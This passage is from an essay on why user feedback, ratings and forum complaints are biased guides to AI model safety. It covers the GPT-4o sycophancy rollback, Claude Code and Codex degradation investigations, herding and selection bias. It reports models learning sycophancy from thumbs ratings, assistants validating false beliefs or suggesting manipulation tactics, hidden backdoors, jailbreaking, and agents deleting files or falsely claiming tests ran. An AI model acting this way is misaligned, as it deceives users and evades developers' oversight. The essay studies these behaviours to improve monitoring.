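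The second protest was about GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI had withdrawn in August 2025 and soon restored. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that users were "revolting", partly because they found the newer model cold. They posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one user who called the model "a vital accessibility aid" and another who described it as support for people with chronic illness, disabilities and neurodivergence.

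The protest is consistent with the 0.1% figure, but the percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. If 0.1% of 800 million people chose GPT-4o, that was 800,000 people. OpenAI did not say whether it was counting daily or weekly users, so the number may have been lower, though probably still in the hundreds of thousands.

Most people in the denominator could not have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). If, hypothetically, 5% of users were paying, then 2% of those able to choose GPT-4o did so each day. The daily figure also leaves out anyone who stopped using ChatGPT when the model first disappeared, and anyone who used GPT-4o only now and then.

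By then, GPT-4o was a niche product that people had to pay for and deliberately select. The theoretical study *Reviews and self-selection bias with operational implications* predicts that self-selection inflates ratings most for niche products. A survey of GPT-4o's remaining users would probably have produced excellent ratings, but those ratings would have been a poor guide to how well the model would suit other people.

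OpenAI nevertheless let a small group influence the product for everyone. It says it brought GPT-4o back in 2025 after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", and that this feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The decision may have been sensible, since the group had identified a real difference between the models. But OpenAI could not learn from this feedback whether other users wanted a warmer assistant.

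### Who writes software feedback

In the survey by Tizard and colleagues, only 31% of respondents had ever written feedback about software in an app store, on a product forum or on social media, and 13% had done so on a product forum. Of those who had, 78% had used just one of the three channels, so a developer who reads only its own forum misses most of the people who write feedback.

People who write on forums also differ from those who don't. Men were more likely than women to have written on a product forum (18% versus 8%), as were people who had worked in the software industry (20% versus 12% of everyone else) and people who used a computer more than eight hours a day (24% versus 9% of those who used one for one to four hours). Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, were nearly twice as likely to have posted as Windows users. People under 25 were about half as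 likely as older people to have written on a forum, but almost as likely to have written in an app store.

Tizard and colleagues recruited respondents, 62% of whom were students, through social media, a university's volunteer pool and public places in Auckland. Respondents also reported their habits from memory. The exact percentages may therefore not hold for other groups, but the differences between men and women and between software professionals and others were large and statistically significant.

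ChatGPT's users look rather different from this typical forum writer. OpenAI's own study of ChatGPT use, as summarised by Gizmodo, found that people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of messages, and that the share of users with typically masculine first names fell from about 80% in 2022 to 48% in June 2025. If men and women who use ChatGPT wrote on forums at the rates in Tizard's survey, men would make up about two thirds of the writers despite being slightly less than half of the users.

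Subject matter differs in the same way. Developer forums exist mainly for people who write software, but only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concern programming, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Independent communities cover more of everyday use. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analyzed posts on the largest ChatGPT subreddit and found that outages, login problems, lost conversations and failed inputs each account for only about 2% to 4% of the material. Other posts discuss using ChatGPT as a therapist or companion.

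These differences distort an estimate only if the groups also differ in how often they encounter the fault. If a crash affects men and women equally, a forum with too many men can still give an accurate estimate of the share of users affected, as long as its posters are otherwise typical. But bad advice about pregnancy mostly affects women, and an assistant that does pupils' homework for them mostly affects the young, so a forum of male professional programmers will contain little about either problem.

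Rating a response with a button inside the product takes less effort than posting on a forum, but users rarely do it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, 372 developers had about 36,000 exchanges with Cider Chat over nine weeks and rated 0.6% of them. People who used the AI research tools in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) rated fewer than 2% of the reports they received.

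Less is known about how satisfied these raters are compared with everyone else. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes them as mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied. In its tests on simulated feedback, a plain average of the ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, but the size of that error depends on selection rates that the researchers chose. By design, *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed only ChatGPT users who had sent feedback. Of the 526 respondents, 76% had used the thumbs buttons and 29% had written something.

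The mix of people who respond can also change. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the model had changed, users trusted it more, or different people had started sending feedback.

### Who is missing

People who quit are the easiest to overlook. The extended *Voice of the Users* (Tizard, Rietz and colleagues, 2021) reports a second survey, which asked 936 people why they had said nothing when software disappointed them. For app stores, 78% agreed that they would look for another app instead. Someone who switches chatbots after a bad answer may likewise cancel their subscription without giving any feedback.

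Others stay but read instead of posting. For forums, 83% of respondents agreed that they would look for an existing answer instead of posting. The number of posts therefore understates well-known faults the most, because once a thread explains a problem, later users who have it have no reason to post. A few respondents gave other reasons for avoiding forums, such as not wanting to create an account or to have their words used against them years later.

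Children and teenagers are almost absent from product forums. None of the 61 respondents under 18 in the first survey, all aged 16 or 17, had ever written on one. With so few respondents, the true share could be as high as about 5%, still well below the 13% for the whole sample. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT messages, the most widely cited account of how people use ChatGPT, excluded under-18s. Parents and teachers may post on a young person's behalf, but only about what they see.

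People in crisis have particular reasons to stay silent. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations. To report a harmful answer on a public forum, someone in that position would have to describe a private emergency to strangers, possibly while it was still happening. Those who do write about using ChatGPT for therapy may be the ones who did well. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, "helped" and "support" are among the words that most distinguish posts about therapy from posts about companionship. But a word count can't show whether ChatGPT helped these people, and it leaves out anyone who was too unwell to write.

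The worst outcomes may be reported outside these forums. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* notes that OpenAI faces several wrongful-death lawsuits that mention GPT-4o. Whatever the courts decide about the model's role, the people who died could not report what had happened, and their cases became public through legal action by others. Meanwhile, users who valued the model were campaigning to keep it.

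Language and geography exclude many more people. A user who speaks only Hausa or Urdu can talk to ChatGPT but would struggle to describe a fault on an English-language forum, and the people who do post there may be unable to spot faults in the model's Hausa. Feedback habits also vary by country. Tizard and colleagues cite an earlier study of Apple's app store in which men wrote 83% of the reviews in India and women wrote 67% in Australia, with gender guessed from usernames. When Tizard and colleagues compared German and Chinese software users in 2021, they found little earlier research on how culture affects feedback.

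*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) tries to fill part of this gap with 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Participants were paid to share their chat histories. Two thirds were men, all were comfortable with digital technology, and all did paid online piecework. The paper states that its estimates describe this group and not the four countries. Its advantage over a forum is that participants shared ordinary conversations as well as ones that had gone wrong.

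Some of the people a model harms never use it. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which the AI wrote the user's romantic messages word for word, said when to send them and suggested psychological manipulation tactics. The user may have been delighted, but the recipient probably never learned that an AI had written the messages, and so had no reason to complain to its developer. Meng's formula, applied to a population of users, excludes the recipient, so the data would miss the harm even if every user posted.

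## Why user satisfaction is a poor measure of safety

Even if every user rated every conversation honestly, so that self-selection no longer distorted the average rating, the rating would still be a poor guide to safety. A thumbs-up means the user liked an answer. An answer is safe if it doesn't put the user or anyone else at serious risk, and the user often can't judge that.

A user may like or dislike a conversation, and the conversation may be safe or unsafe, which gives four combinations. The table shows invented counts of each for 1,000 conversations with an old version of an assistant and 1,000 with a new, more agreeable one.

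| Case | Example | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked and safe | The assistant fixes a bug, and the fix works | 800 | 850 |
| Disliked and safe | It correctly warns that a business plan will lose money | 150 | 70 |
| Disliked and unsafe | It deletes a user's files without asking | 20 | 15 |
| Liked and unsafe | It confirms a user's wrong self-diagnosis, so the user doesn't see a doctor | 30 | 65 |

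The new version produces more unsafe conversations, 80 instead of 50, because the assistant confirms more wrong beliefs. Yet it looks better on every count that a developer could make from the ratings. The share of liked conversations rises from 83% to 91.5%, and the number of disliked ones falls by half. A developer who read every disliked conversation would also find fewer unsafe ones, 15 instead of 20.

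Collecting more ratings would not reveal this. Someone other than the user has to judge the answer, or the same user has to judge it again after seeing what it led to.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in trials, then withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

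OpenAI trains such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

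Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which OpenAI uses to compare versions by thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The results were favourable, but thumbs ratings had also helped train the model. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better.

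Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

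Users therefore helped to expose a fault that users' ratings had probably helped to cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the case, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. Neither statement identifies the channels people used, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI's own forum contributed.

Complaints may have worked where ratings failed because a few reports are enough to reveal a problem, whereas a pleased majority outweighs a worried minority in an average rating. A complaint can also describe a pattern across many answers that each seem harmless alone.

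### How users rated potentially harmful conversations

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that would help only if people come to dislike the conversations that harm them.

Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". According to Anthropic, the potential was severe in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for moral judgements and one in 6,000 for decisions. The risk to beliefs came most often from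 Claude validating what the user already thought, and only rarely from Claude making something up.

The researchers then graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. In all three categories, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A developer searching its best-rated conversations for examples of good behaviour would therefore find a disproportionate number of potentially harmful ones.

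The share of thumbs-up fell well below average when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, with users adopting Claude's moral judgements or sending messages that Claude had written for them. This seems to support OpenAI's plan to ask about satisfaction later, but the finding is partly circular. The researchers often recognised these cases by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly. These cases also leave out people who regretted taking Claude's advice but never told Claude.

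Users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving more thumbs-up than average. Some of them had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money, and most still held the belief. A survey a month later might well have found them just as satisfied.

The ratings are also hard to interpret because each one covers a whole conversation. A user may have liked some other part of it, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People with extreme experiences are again over-represented. The grading was approximate too. It came within one step of a human's grade more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-step scale. Still, if users had noticed the problem and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower.

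### Do users always prefer agreement?

How strongly people favour agreement depends on who they are and what they ask. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how far answers validated the user's claims, then checked which answers people had preferred. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between answers from two models, people preferred the more validating answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less validating one in 19.8%. The two answers were equally validating in just over half of pairs.

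The gap was much wider where validation could do harm. It was 23.4 points when users made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, and it was twice as wide for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones. But in Community Alignment, a dataset for which researchers recruited people in five countries to compare answers, the gap for mistaken moral claims was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred the less validating answer. The questions and answers in the two datasets also differed, so the choice of judges may explain only part of the difference in the gap. A thumbs button is more like Chatbot Arena, because the people who press it judge answers to their own questions.

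Ratings are not the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The researchers think most of the sycophancy came from the texts and example answers developers had chosen for earlier stages.

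Unlike GPT-4o, these models did not learn from live user ratings, so the result doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation. But it suggests that a developer could leave user ratings out of training and still produce a sycophantic model that users might rate highly.

### Angry posts and dangerous faults

Forum users also explain what happened, so a developer might look for the most serious faults in the angriest posts. Abrahams, Jiao and colleagues (2012), in *Vehicle defect discovery from social media*, tested this idea on 4,500 threads from forums for Honda, Toyota and Chevrolet owners. They selected threads that often mentioned parts known to fail. Three people trained in automotive engineering then sorted the threads into safety defects, which could cause serious injury or death; performance defects, such as a broken radio; and everything else.

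Negative words were no more common in threads about safety defects (26.7 per thousand words) than in other threads (27.6), and positive words were slightly more common (32.6 against 29.7). Car owners could be very negative about a failed air conditioner and quite calm about a dangerous defect. One owner whose speedometer was stuck at zero just asked how to get it working.

The word list counted "light" as positive, which explains part of the result. A post about a faulty brake light therefore scored six positive words, although it praised nothing. The method is still flawed, because a developer using the same list would make the same mistake.

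Abrahams and colleagues found that "smoke words", which were especially common in threads about defects or safety problems, were a much better guide to safety defects than positive words. Their chi-squared statistic, which is higher when the link to safety defects is stronger, was about 380 for the safety smoke words but only 22 for positive words. This comparison favours the smoke words, because the researchers had picked them from the same Honda and Toyota threads. On Chevrolet threads, which they had kept aside, the figure fell to 111, partly because there were only half as many threads, but the link was still strong. In *An Integrated Text Analytic Framework for Product Defect Discovery*, a later study, Abrahams, Fan and colleagues again found that distinctive terms and product features indicated defects and that sentiment did not.

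A post complaining that an assistant has become useless may be angrier than one mentioning that it falsely reported running tests, but a safety team should read the post about the tests first. A list of smoke words for AI might include "deleted", "without asking" and "said it had". The car studies did not test such a list, and it would miss any kind of fault its makers had not thought of.

Experts would also have to help build it. In a pilot for the 2012 study, pairs of business students agreed only 77% of the time on whether a thread described a safety defect, a performance defect or neither. The researchers concluded that non-experts find it hard to judge how serious a defect is. The volunteers who sort posts on an AI forum may have the same difficulty.

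### What written complaints add

A user who explains what went wrong can give a developer information that automated checks miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model insert errors into good answers. In one example, the model changed a command to delete inactive accounts from a database into one that deleted every account. The researchers then asked a larger and a smaller model to improve the faulty answers, with and without feedback describing the error. They repeated the test on real conversations in which users had complained.

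| Faulty answers | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Larger | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors | Smaller | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

Even a statement that something was wrong, with no further detail, raised the larger model's success rate by about 3 points and the smaller one's by about 10. A thumbs-down without a comment may therefore be useful too.

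The researchers also looked at real conversations in which a model had fixed the problem only when it had the feedback. A third model judged whether the answer revised with feedback was better than the one revised without it. It chose the fixed answer in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Further tests suggested that models are worse at judging answers that they cannot fix themselves. A developer who replaced user complaints with automated judges would therefore probably miss some of the faults that its own models can't detect.

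The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for inserted errors, because a model classified each problem as gone or not, and on real conversations its classifications agreed only weakly with a human's. The experiment also begins after someone has noticed the fault. The model that created each inserted error also wrote the "user" feedback, so that feedback was based on exact information about what was wrong.

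An earlier paper, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), found such feedback noisy as training data. Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, with or without the feedback, for conversations in which users had expressed dissatisfaction. In one comparison, a small model trained on the answers written with feedback scored higher than one trained on the other answers on a test of short questions (6.86 against 6.38), but lower on a test of longer, harder ones (23.4 against 28.0).

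Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automated judges hid the benefit of feedback in this earlier work. That is plausible, but they trained no models themselves, so the disagreement about whether training on feedback helps is unresolved. This disagreement matters less for monitoring, because a complaint can alert a safety team to a real fault even if training on thousands of such complaints would not improve the model.

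### Which problems users can report

Users complain only if they notice what the assistant did and object to it. The programmer whose assistant deleted a test could complain only after noticing that the test was gone. Someone whose files had disappeared would certainly object.

Sycophancy is harder to notice, but *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who recognised it. Some blamed training that rewards answers people like, while others suspected a business decision to keep users engaged. A sycophantic answer that pleases one user may therefore prompt another to complain. But the people misled by flattery are probably the least likely to report it.

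Subtle errors are even harder for users to notice. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed an automated judge the original answers beside versions with inserted errors, it picked the original at least 96% of the time. A user sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with. Even the study's annotators, one of whom specialised in code and mathematics, found it too difficult to compare two revised answers, because the answers were long and covered so many subjects. Someone who runs a bad database command will soon discover the mistake, but a student who is taught a cause and its effect the wrong way round may never find out.

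A hidden backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary users don't type the phrase, so they have nothing to complain about. An attacker who knows the phrase has no reason to report the backdoor.

People who misuse a model can see what it has done and are pleased with the result. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they saw users praising models for complying with inappropriate requests. Some were "jailbreaking" the model (getting it to ignore its safety rules) and used praise to encourage it to go further. People who misuse a model are unlikely to post about it on a forum, so a developer has to find such cases in its logs, including conversations that users rated highly, or learn of them from the victims.

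## Whether a burst of complaints reflects a real fault

Complaints about a model may suddenly multiply because the model has developed a fault or because of herding, in which earlier posts or votes change what later users post or how they vote. If a hundred people complain only because they read the same post, the developer learns little more from their complaints than from that post.

Suppose a post saying that the model has become worse is twice as likely to appear if there is a new fault as if there isn't. Ten independent posts then multiply the odds of a fault by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. But if nine of them only echo the first, and would have done so with or without a fault, the ten posts only double the odds, as would a hundred posts if 99 were echoes.

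Most bursts probably fall between these extremes. Some people who read a complaint may repeat it without having noticed a problem themselves, or may start blaming the model for failures they used to blame on their own instructions. Others may recognise a real fault that they hadn't thought worth reporting. Their posts add evidence even though an earlier post prompted them, but counting posts doesn't distinguish them from the others.

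### How earlier votes and ratings influence later ones

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested herding on a news site similar to Reddit. In a five-month experiment with 101,281 comments, they randomly raised some comments' scores and lowered others. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a raised score was 32% more likely to up-vote it than to up-vote an untouched comment, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Comments with lowered scores attracted more down-votes, but also extra up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting the score, and the two effects cancelled out.

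An up-vote on a complaint endorses it, so if the result carries over to AI forums, a few early up-votes could make a complaint look more popular than it otherwise would, while a loyal customer's early down-vote would have little lasting effect on its score. But a 25% increase is far too small to explain a sudden tenfold rise. The experiment also found herding on politics, culture and business but not on IT, the topic closest to complaints about software, and it measured votes, which take less effort than posts.

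Earlier votes might have changed people's opinions, or just brought out different voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the team found little sign of different voters and some evidence of changed opinions.

On shopping sites, earlier ratings seem to affect who posts as well. Moe and Schweidel (2012), in *Online Product Opinions*, found that positive ratings encouraged people to post and negative ones discouraged them. Infrequent posters tended to follow the crowd, while active posters tried to stand out from it. The researchers' summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, *What Influences Customers' Online Comments*, describes 2,436 people's ratings of 200 products. It adds that active customers stood out by rating products lower, and that harsh critics discouraged satisfied customers from posting. A forum could then make every customer seem unhappy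 even though the product had not changed.

Ratings can also fall without any copying. Godes and Silva (2012), in *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*, found that each new rating of a book was on average lower than the one before, after accounting for the date, the book and the reviewer. One explanation they support is that buyers find it harder to learn from earlier reviews when the reviewers differ greatly, so more of them buy books they dislike and give low ratings out of real disappointment. A thread of complaints that grows harsher is therefore weak evidence of either a worsening model or herding.

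### Publicity and reports of side effects

In medicine, reports of side effects have sometimes risen sharply while the drug stayed the same. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers covered patients' complaints early the next year, and television news began covering them in September. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted the side-effect reports that reached the national monitoring centre.

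| Period | Average reports a month |
|---|---|
| Before any coverage | 6 |
| Newspaper coverage | 25.5 |
| Television coverage | 79 |

Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. The total fell back to its earlier level after the coverage ended. One bulletin told viewers that more than 200 people had already reported reactions, which could itself have prompted more reports.

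MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice common symptoms and blame the drug. But coverage may also have persuaded people to report symptoms they'd already had for months. The researchers cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions reach a national database, so many would have been left to report. Reports of dizziness, which the bulletins had not mentioned, also rose, from 0.2 to 7 a month. Monthly counts can't distinguish new symptoms from old ones reported late.

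France had a much larger wave of complaints in 2017, after a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of the thyroid drug Levothyrox amid heavy media coverage. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of all those collected there that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. The paper cites researchers who could find no pharmacological explanation.

Official warnings seem to affect reporting less than television does. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) compared reports for 43 drugs in the six months before and after an FDA alert. They made the same comparison around a sham date five quarters before each alert. Reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham dates, and by at least 50% after seven of each.

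The sham dates were an imperfect comparison, though. Hoffman and colleagues found that over a full year, reports of the specific side effects named in the alerts rose by a median of 59% after sham dates and fell by a median of 5% after real ones. The year after a sham date is the year before the alert, when rising reports may have caught the FDA's attention. This would make the alerts look less influential than they were. Still, the comparison shows that reports often rise by half without an announcement.

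### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users began complaining that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Released | What Anthropic changed | Effect on users | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the interface seem frozen | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
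| 26 March | It began clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug kept clearing it on every later turn | Claude forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools | 10 April |
| 16 April | It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed inconsistent, and Anthropic at first found them hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. Someone who had set the effort to high would not have noticed the first change, and someone who never left a session idle would not have encountered the second. Either could honestly have told other users that nothing was wrong.

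Anthropic's own checks failed for a different reason in each case. Tests of the first change had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent, but the company accepted this in exchange for speed. The bug in the second change got through code reviews, automated tests and staff use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. Several weeks of testing found no decline from the third change, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests during the investigation, scores on one of them fell by 3%.

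Anthropic calls the idle session a "corner case", but it was normal for some people. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open at once and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. A fault that is rare across all sessions can therefore affect a few heavy users almost constantly, and they may be the people most likely to post.

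Anthropic says it found and fixed the problems because people used the `/feedback` command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, described reading the transcripts of five feedback reports whose identifiers a user had supplied. The company's records showed that these sessions had run at high effort, which ruled out the first change as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, but had answered correctly on turns with deep reasoning.

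Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a setting that lets the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic's final account does not list it among the three causes. The company may have traced the behaviour to something else, or the complaints may have had a fourth cause.

The most detailed public complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judged that the symptoms closely matched the confirmed causes, although this did not show that every claim was true. One claim was that the depth of Claude's thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny replied that the stored files could omit reasoning that Claude had done, but he also said the switch to adaptive thinking on 9 February could have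 had an effect.

Users were right that something had gone wrong with Claude Code, but their reports did not establish how much worse it had become, or why. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that one security company measured a 47% drop in code quality, compared with 3% in Anthropic's test, although the two measured different things. Many users also suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, but some users had little reason to believe this because its public statements had implied for weeks that users were largely to blame.

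### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

The complaints about Claude in 2025 also came from three overlapping faults, this time in the systems that run the models. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers on 5 August. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made this much worse on 29 August, and the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word.

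The routing was "sticky", meaning that if one request went to the wrong server, the user's next requests probably did too. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 requests and 0.8% of the requests go wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 55% of users get at least one bad answer, but almost nobody gets more than four. If each user's requests always go to the same server, eight users get only bad answers and the other 992 get none. Anthropic's system was between the two, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

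The platform mattered even more. On Google's cloud service, the routing error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. In a Hacker News discussion, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a programmer who used Claude through that service said they had never noticed a decline and thought online reports had exaggerated the problem. Another commenter replied that a fault affecting 30% of Claude Code users was huge.

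Anthropic's privacy rules made these faults harder to investigate, and the company had no clear way to match online complaints to recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's change. Even so, the company thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for "detailed community reports" that had helped it isolate the faults.

### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

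Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's usage figures showed no obvious decline, but the company assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time. On 31 October, the Codex team reported that it had found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline in performance (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

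The team did confirm several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The model also became less accurate when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, and a growing share of sessions used this feature. Some users may therefore have had worse results because they were using Codex differently.

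A few complaints had described a more dangerous problem. When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted and recreated it, so an interruption between the two steps could leave the user without the file. A safety team that dismissed the whole burst as herding would have missed this.

The evidence did not support other suspicions. Users said that Codex had become slower, but average response times had improved. The model did sometimes retry tasks with longer and longer waiting times. Tests found no decline caused by web search, recent changes to the prompt, or any version of the command-line program since 0.40.

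The investigation missed at least one real fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch writes that a version released on 1 October removed settings that some programs need to find their software libraries. The programs still worked, but they used slower methods without warning. In Fitch's test, a calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with steps to reproduce the fault, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

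Fitch's page is partly an advertisement for Fitch's skills, but OpenAI credits the investigation in its release notes. OpenAI's tests of different versions probably missed the fault because it appeared only on computers with particular setups. The fault can't explain the first complaints, which began two weeks before the faulty version came out, and nobody has shown how many of the later complaints it caused. Herding may have added to the burst, but OpenAI did not test for that.

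### Telling herding from a fault

Complaints in several places are better evidence than complaints in one, but only if the people in each place have not read the same posts. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August 2025, users were sharing examples of Claude's mistakes on Reddit, X and YouTube. People also speculated that Anthropic was deliberately limiting the model's performance, which the company denied. Both claims spread, so their spread could not show which was true. Reports sent privately through a bug command are more independent because users can't see one another's, although they may have read about the problem elsewhere. Merging public complaints into one thread makes them less independent, because everyone who posts there can read the others first.

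A monitor can also compare the start of a burst with the release log. Developers change their products so often that some matches will be accidental. If a company makes changes on a third of all days, chosen at random, about 70% of bursts will begin on the day of a change or within the next two days by chance. To account for this, a monitor can adapt the sham dates used by Hoffman and colleagues and check whether complaints rise more after real changes than after days without one.

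Complaints are the clearest evidence of a real fault when they follow an unannounced change. Users knew when GPT-5-Codex came out, so they may have been looking for differences. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it distributed requests. Users could not have known this, so expectation can't explain why complaints jumped that day. A fix can provide similar evidence. If complaints about forgetfulness fell after Anthropic corrected the idle-session bug on 10 April but before it published its explanation on 23 April, the explanation could not have caused the drop. Anthropic has not published counts of these complaints.

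If a fault affects one version, its users should complain more than everyone else. Suppose 60% of users have the newest version but 48 of 50 complaints come from them. If the version made no difference and people posted independently, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 200 million times. But if the first post blamed the new version, people with older ones may have assumed the discussion didn't concern them. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing details that users can't see, such as which hardware handled a request. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI redesigned its feedback command to record this. People outside the company can compare only what posters mention, such as the version or cloud service.

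The best evidence available to outsiders is detail they can reproduce. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one person wrote that the tool kept hanging, another that it was almost unusable for small tasks, and a third wrote just "Me too." They may all have had real problems, but a reader can't tell whether they had the same one. Fitch's report included a short command that anyone could run inside and outside Codex to compare the results. Anyone who ran it and got the same result would have added a new observation.

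The third of the 2025 faults in Claude shows why failed attempts to reproduce an intermittent fault prove little. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there as a precaution.

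## What moderation removes from the record

Outsiders who want to compare versions, check dates or reproduce a fault can use only the posts that moderators leave up. Moderators have good reasons to remove many posts, but some sensible rules lead them to remove reports of serious faults more often than other posts. A forum can therefore lose those reports even if nobody intends to hide them.

### What can happen to a post

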